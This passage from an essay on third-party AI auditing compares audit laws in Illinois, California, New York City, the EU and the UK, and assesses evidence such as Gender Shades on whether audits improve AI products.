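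The developer chooses the auditor and does not need the state's approval beforehand. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer must give the auditor access to all the materials that the audit reasonably requires, but may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. If the developer chooses a poor auditor, the state will probably learn of it only from the audit report, which the developer may redact before sending it.

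Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 0.2% of that revenue, and for the largest developers it is trivial. Reputational damage may be a stronger reason to comply.

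The first Illinois audits may also take place before California has designated any verification organisations, and up to a year before its register opens. Developers will therefore have to choose their first auditor without much help from either scheme.

### Virginia, Congress and the White House accord

Virginia came closest to licensing. As first introduced, House Bill 797 would have let verification organisations apply for a licence from the Virginia Information Technologies Agency, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). Legislators then reduced the bill to a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) directs the commission to study whether a framework for such organisations is feasible, what risks and measurable standards exist, and what it would cost. The commission must examine licensing only if it recommends a framework.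 Its report was due by 1 November 2026, and the Transparency Coalition expected legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the process worked as intended.

Members of Congress have also considered licensing independent verification organisations. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft released on 4 June 2026, included a licence requirement for them but has not become law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026). OpenAI supported California's two laws but would prefer federal rules, partly so that assessors' qualifications are consistent, its chief global affairs officer wrote in a post quoted by MLex (2026). Consistent rules would spare developers from finding a different auditor for each state, but would also give large developers a single set of rules to lobby over.

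On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord with some of the largest AI companies. Signatories are to monitor risks, set up internal controls, and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. At each company, a committee of independent board members is to oversee the findings and the company's response.

Desai complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to do these assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a team for three months of testing, another could pay a friendly consultancy to read its policies for three days, and both could announce that they had kept the same commitment.

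Schellman would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms like itself, and Desai's article praises the joint AICPA and AIUC certification. But her criticism doesn't depend on accreditation being the right remedy, since a reader who thinks accreditation is overrated would still want to know whether the assessor had helped design the controls.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that Anthropic had already proposed more specific terms in June. Under these terms, evaluators should have no financial interest in the developer, should see unredacted risk reports, and should generally be free to publish their concerns. The terms cover independence and access better than competence, which is harder to define briefly.

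### The British roadmap

Britain's approach has been to build a market for AI assurance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted over 524 companies in the UK market, which was worth about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It estimated that the market could be worth more than £18.8 billion in 2035 if the country removes barriers to adopting AI. Independent outside firms made up a relatively small part of the market.

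The roadmap compared professional certification for individuals with accreditation for firms, and leaned towards starting with individuals, with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework as groundwork. That order makes sense because an accreditation body needs agreed methods to check a firm against, and many kinds of AI audit have none. A professional body can already teach and examine people on sampling, conflicts of interest, and the limits of benchmarks. But certification alone does little to stop an auditor's firm from rewarding lenient reports.

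The roadmap's status is now less clear, because Keir Starmer's government, which published it, ended in 2026.

### Should AI auditors need a licence?

The case for licensing auditors is that buyers, such as the insurance regulator, can't easily tell a careful audit from a careless one, since both may report an error rate of 1.2%. If careless audits are cheaper, careful auditors will lose business. A licence would set a minimum standard for everyone, and the risk of losing it would give auditors a reason to do careful work even if it displeased the client. Concern for their reputation can also discourage auditors from being careless. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But a three-person consultancy has much less reputation to lose, and its founders could start again under another name.

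Opponents reply that it is too early. BSA, a software industry group, told MLex that AI standards are still developing and that California should build on national and international work instead of creating a separate regime. BSA's members would have to pay for audits, so its caution is unsurprising, but people who favour outside assessment see part of the problem too. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls assessing AI systems an open technical and policy challenge, and says it is hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. A licensing exam written today could test people on methods that turn out not to work.

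Cost is a second objection. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that a register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' analysis of a 2025 draft of AB 1405. If 100 auditors shared that cost through fees, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. The entire pymetrics audit cost only slightly more than $100,000. The signed law caps the fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme, so the agency could charge less. But a licence that included exams and inspections would presumably cost more than a register.

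High fixed costs favour large firms, which can spread them over hundreds of clients. Large firms also have staff to sit on the committees that write the rules, and might support requirements that their own employees already meet. If the rules required every lead auditor to be a licensed accountant, for example, many of the people best at testing models would have to work for accounting firms or leave the field. A shortage of auditors would also raise prices for small developers. Desai concedes that assurance would leave gaps in the market if smaller firms couldn't afford it.

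Requiring a licence for all AI audits would be premature, but it could already make sense for narrow, mandatory audits with settled criteria, such as the bias audits that New York City requires for hiring tools. An examiner could give applicants a set of hiring data, some of it faulty, and see whether they calculate the impact ratios correctly and notice the faults. Nobody could write an equally fair exam on whether a frontier model might escape its developer's control. For that work, it is more useful to publish the audit team's qualifications and methods and let other experts criticise the result.

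### Who is liable for a wrong opinion?

Suppose the firm concludes that the claims tool met its 2% limit, but 5% of the payments turn out to be wrong. The new state laws don't settle who should pay for the resulting losses. The Illinois penalties that Levi and colleagues describe apply to developers. In California, a registered auditor who breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the Attorney General, but AB 1405 sets no damages for people who relied on a bad report.

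California's legislators decided how far an audit protects the audited company. An early version of SB 813 would have made certification a defence against claims for injury or damage. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. The signed law drops both. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the standards identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

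This was probably the right choice, because legal protection would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. But the choice also removed one of the main reasons to volunteer for an audit, and audits carry legal risks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns that audit findings may become evidence against the developer in investigations and lawsuits, and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. A developer that takes this advice too far could hide the findings that the audit was meant to make public.

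The closest guide to the liability of AI auditors is the law on accountants. A client can normally sue its auditor for breaking their contract or for careless work, although the contract may cap the damages. It is harder for other readers of the audit report to sue. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court held that an auditor generally owes a duty of care in carrying out an audit only to its client. People whom the auditor specifically meant to influence may still be able to sue over a careless misstatement, and fraud claims follow separate rules.

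If courts treat AI auditors the same way, a second insurer that bought the claims tool after reading the report might have no negligence claim against the firm, because the firm wrote the report for the regulator. This is one reason for a report to name its intended users. Whether courts will follow the accounting cases is uncertain, particularly for certificates that a vendor displays to every potential customer.

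An opinion can also be wrong even if no one was careless, because a properly drawn random sample can still be unrepresentative by chance. To establish negligence, a court would have to look at how the firm drew the sample, who judged the payments, and which warnings the firm ignored. California's registered auditors must keep the documents behind their results for at least 10 years, so that evidence should still exist for a covered audit.

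## What have AI audits achieved so far?

New York City has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of their automated hiring tools since July 2023. New York is a good place to look first for evidence that mandatory audits work, because researchers have studied both the published reports and the auditors who write them.

### New York's missing reports

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits, about four months after the law took effect. The students searched as job applicants would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. After checking the results and emailing the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about a tool (3%). Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

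These figures don't prove widespread noncompliance, because an employer without a published report may not have needed one. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and in practice the employer decides whether it does. Two employers can use the same software, and only the one that gives its scores more weight has to publish an audit.

Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance", meaning that outsiders who find no report can't tell whether the employer had to publish one. The employer might use no such tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided its tool isn't covered. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit it chose not to publish. It might have sent applicants the notice by email or post, or put the documents where nobody could find them. Only some of these are breaches. Of the 26 employers that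 answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

One employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools because of the law. The law has changed how some employers hire, but it isn't clear that applicants benefit, because employers don't have to publish anything about bias among human recruiters.

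Null compliance also makes the good results hard to interpret. The 18 employers had posted 13 distinct reports containing 386 impact ratios. Only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Most of the tools may have treated groups similarly, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. Those employers had a reason to, because the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in an expensive discrimination case. One employer had removed a report with low ratios from its website before the study began, though the researchers could not find out why.

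### What the auditors said

Interviews with auditors make the second explanation more likely. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. Wright and colleagues, who worked on the companion study, report that several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some also believed that many, if not most, of the tools on the market had ratios below 0.8.

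The auditors often struggled to get data. The law puts duties on employers, but the software vendor usually holds the records and doesn't have to cooperate. One auditor said they had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Some clients had never recorded applicants' race or sex, and a few believed that this made bias impossible. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women. Auditors reported that people in the field guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city's rules prohibit this.

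The same auditor pointed out that the city gave almost no guidance on sampling, so a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows of data "that would give stellar results". An insurer that chose which payments its auditor checked could do the same.

The people Groves and colleagues interviewed also did different jobs. Some prepared clients for an audit, some conducted it, some advised on repairs, and some certified that another auditor had worked properly. They disagreed about whether one firm could both audit and advise. Two did not call themselves auditors because they wanted to give advice, which they also found more profitable.

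The interviews contain some evidence of benefits. One auditor said the work had made clients think about responsible AI and left them with a single document describing their system. Another said some clients shared little data at first but gave full access once early results showed a problem. These are auditors' assessments of their own work, and no one has measured whether applicants were treated better afterwards.

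Groves and colleagues interviewed only a few people working under one law. *Who Audits the Auditors?* surveyed the wider field, collecting 152 anonymous responses and interviewing ten industry leaders. Its recommendations included legally requiring owners of AI systems to undergo audits against clearly defined standards and to disclose key findings. New York required both an audit and a published summary, and its experience suggests that these duties achieve little if companies can decide for themselves whether they apply.

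### Low ratios and missing people

A larger collection of New York audits shows worse results than the first 13 reports. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports published by early November 2024, which contained 116 audits. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

The two findings are consistent because Wright and colleagues counted ratios, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits. An audit with 19 ratios above 0.8 and one below it would be among the 53%, even though 95% of its ratios were above 0.8. Neither figure is an estimate for all hiring tools in New York, because both studies could examine only what employers and vendors had published.

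The published ratios may also be wrong, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *x* applicants have no recorded race, and all of them might belong to one group, that group's selection rate lies between these limits:

selected ÷ (assessed + *x*) and (selected + *x*) ÷ (assessed + *x*)

The call-centre software in an earlier example assessed 300 Black applicants and selected 129, or 43%, for an impact ratio of 0.86. Suppose it also assessed 60 people whose race nobody recorded. If all 60 were Black and it selected none of them, the group's selection rate would be 129 out of 360, or 36%, and its impact ratio would fall to 0.72. If all 60 were Black and it selected all of them, the ratio would be 1.05. The audit therefore could not rule out a ratio below 0.8.

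Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty for audits that often report ratios to two decimal places.

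Some reports had little to do with real hiring. The law allows auditors to use test data if there aren't enough real records, and at least one audit relied on scores from a random-number function, which can't show whether a tool favours anyone. Other auditors pooled data from several employers, so an employer could post an audit with little or no data on its own applicants.

The annual audit requirement also seems to have been weak. The researchers found 2024 successors to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so readers could compare the two only if they had saved a copy of the first.

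### How the city enforced its law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the agency responsible for New York City's AI hiring law, covering July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

The agency relied mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's information line with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes one case in which the operator told the caller to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying, especially because applicants can rarely tell whether a tool rejected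 them.

The agency had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and the publication of results. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

Those 32 companies came from lists that academics and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled by looking for published audits. An employer that published a poor audit could therefore attract a review it would have avoided by publishing nothing. This gave employers another reason not to publish their audits.

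The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, to study why it received so few, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt write that the agency has not promised to fix the largest gap, though they work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

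### Europe's platform audits

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission names the companies that need an audit, which avoids the problem of missing audits. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditors check whether companies meet duties ranging from writing clear terms of service to managing "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content. These are audits of legal compliance, but AI is central to many of the risks because recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees, affect how far harmful material spreads.

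The first 19 audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) appeared in late 2024. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of them. Under EU rules, auditors must provide reasonable assurance (text on Lexaris). BDO (2025) planned its audit of the social network X to reach that level under ISAE 3000.

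The auditors found many failures. In the first year, every report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In the second year, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion, two received no overall opinion, and only Snapchat and the video site Stripchat did better, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

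A few failures among dozens of duties can lead to a negative overall opinion. Among opinions on individual duties, negative ones fell from 11% to 6% between the two years, and fully positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. Platforms must promptly tell people who report illegal content about the decision and how to challenge it. Failure to meet this duty was the most common failure in the second year, when 43% of the reports contained a negative opinion on it.

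KPMG, one of the auditors, describes the trend as steady improvement. Some of the improvement is probably real, since companies had another year to write missing procedures and translate their terms. But the percentages appear to leave out duties on which the auditors reached no conclusion, and the second year included four new services. X also changed its auditor, which can change the figures.

### Auditors who would not conclude

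X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to give negative opinions on how a platform managed systemic risks. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, advertising and content moderation affected those risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, partly because the Commission was already investigating the same duties and might reach a different view. X then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. BDO's conclusions on individual duties in X's second report were all positive, some with comments, but it gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations.

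Companies may change auditors, and Albert notes that some EU audit rules require it. But anyone comparing X's two reports could see that the negative opinions are gone and mistake this for progress.

BDO was following guidance from an industry group that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. In many cases, the group advises auditors not to give a conclusion on a duty the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may have evidence the auditors haven't seen. In the first year, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received disclaimers on systemic risk for this reason.

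EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties in its DSA audit, although it reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) finds no legal basis for such gaps. An auditor can rarely be sure that nobody else has better evidence, so accepting that doubt as a reason to withhold a conclusion could excuse almost any refusal. Withholding conclusions also deprives outsiders of the auditor's opinion where they most want it.

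Holznagel's other main complaint is about the audit criteria. For Facebook, EY mostly copied the text of the law and added the company's own definitions of vague words. The law requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post illegal content, which Facebook defined as at least seven violations in a year. EY's contract excluded opinions on legal interpretation, so EY could check whether Facebook followed its definition but not whether the definition was too lenient. Publishing the definition was still useful, because readers can now dispute it.

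The auditors were most cautious about algorithms. In its report on YouTube, which Holznagel quotes, EY declined to give any assurance about how the platform's algorithms were built, run or checked. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in other reports. EY did compare YouTube's code and documents with the public description of its recommender system. This is a useful check, but a system can match its description and still recommend harmful videos to teenagers. In the second year, no platform received a negative opinion on the specific duties for recommender systems, but those duties mainly concern explaining the systems and offering users a choice, so the result is not evidence that the systems were safe.

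According to Albert, the Commission had not formally addressed the auditors' refusals by December 2025. That month it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, but its decisions rest on its own findings, so the fine doesn't show that the audits helped. The Commission has since begun evaluating the whole law and asked the public for evidence, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*.

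The 2026 reports are out, and auditors were due to cover more, including a code of conduct on disinformation. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the reports as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". The journalists' outlet built a searchable library of them that people can question through an AI assistant. The library should make omissions easier to spot, but it can't supply evidence that the auditors never collected.

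### A public audit followed by better products

The best-known evidence that an audit can improve AI products comes from researchers no company had hired. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They tested it on 1,270 photographs of politicians from three African and three European countries. Each product was wrong about at most 1% of lighter-skinned men, but about 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women.

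Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 with two more companies. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | In the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
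| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three audited companies had released new versions of their products, which improved most for the group the old versions had served worst. In 2018, the two unaudited companies had error rates similar to those of the audited companies before the audit. One would expect this if public criticism had pushed the audited companies to act.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos doesn't prove that the audit caused the improvement, because nobody had tested those two companies in 2017. They might have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The audited companies also knew which kind of photographs the researchers used, so their software could have improved more on this test than in ordinary use. A lower error rate also leaves open whether anyone should use software to guess people's sex. Still, a fall from 34.5% to 4.1% in little more than a year is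 large, and no published study of New York's hiring audits shows anything similar.

The audit had several advantages over the New York ones. The researchers named the companies, tested them all on the same photographs, and published a figure anyone could understand. The companies could not keep a bad result private, and they knew somebody might test them again. But the researchers could do this only because the companies sold access to their software. To test the insurer's claims tool this way, they would have needed the insurer's payment records.

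### What people take from an audit

An audit can also affect people who use a system or are judged by it if they can understand the report, but most New York applicants probably can't. Only 31% of the documents the students thought might be audit reports actually were. Wright and colleagues concluded that none of the 13 distinct reports explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

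People may also trust an audited product too much. Gerchick and colleagues quote early news reports that the New York law required companies to prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist". The law requires a calculation but sets no pass mark. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. HireVue, as discussed earlier, similarly used a narrow audit to reassure the public about its product more broadly.

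These examples show what companies and journalists wrote, but they don't show what readers believed. Experiments could measure that, though few seem to have been done on assurance for AI. A useful one would give claims staff the same tool and tell half of them, chosen at random, that an auditor had given assurance on its payments for phones and suitcases. Researchers could then count how often each half overruled the tool on claims for broken spectacles, which the audit had left out. If the staff who knew about the audit overruled the tool less often, they would be trusting it where nobody had tested it. A third group could receive the same report with the exclusion on its first line, to test whether a clearer warning helps.

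### Comfort or knowledge?

Much of this record fits the argument of the British accounting scholar Michael Power in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often produce comfort instead of knowledge. People demand an audit because they don't trust an organisation. Inspecting its work directly is expensive and difficult, so auditors examine its internal controls instead. The organisation learns to produce the policies and records that auditors look for, which may have little to do with how well it does its job. Outsiders can't easily judge the quality of the audit, and when a scandal reveals that it was poor, they usually ask for more auditing.

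Power's argument closely fits the DSA audits of systemic risk. The auditors mostly checked whether platforms had procedures for assessing risk, relied on the platforms' definitions, and gave no assurance on the algorithms. The argument fits the rest of those audits less well. A negative opinion for 19 of 23 services offers little comfort, and a finding that a platform answers complaints too slowly is knowledge the platform can act on.

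In New York, auditors had to report results rather than procedures, which should have protected the audits from Power's criticism. They failed for other reasons: reports and data were missing, and the regulator rarely checked. Reporting a number instead of reviewing paperwork is therefore not enough if the company can choose the data or hide the result. The face-analysis audit is the clearest exception to Power's argument, because the researchers tested the products directly and made the companies less comfortable.

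Defenders of AI auditing can reply that financial audit was weak at first too. In 1938 investigators discovered that about $20 million of the assets reported by McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, did not exist. Its auditors had not counted the stock in the warehouses or written to the customers who supposedly owed it money, and neither step was generally required at the time. The American accounting profession made both standard the next year. Congress had already made accountants liable for false figures they certified when companies sold new shares to the public, and after Enron it created a board to inspect auditors. On this view, New York's first audits are a poor start that better rules can fix. An auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues similarly described the city's law as a first attempt that was bound to go badly.

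The comparison is encouraging, but AI auditors may learn from their mistakes more slowly. A company that reports stock it doesn't have eventually runs out of money, and investors then ask what the auditor did. A qualified applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects usually never finds out, so a bad audit of the tool may never cause a scandal. Standards also haven't eliminated bad financial audits. According to Albert, a British regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in late 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X.

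Liability can also make auditors say less. Albert believes that the firms withheld their opinions on systemic risk partly because they feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed. Making them liable for wrong opinions, without limiting when they may refuse to give one, would probably lead to more refusals. Accountants had a clearer task after the McKesson & Robbins case, because their profession required them to go to the warehouse and count the stock. The equivalent for a recommender system would be a required test, such as creating accounts that behave like those of 14-year-olds and recording what the system shows them.
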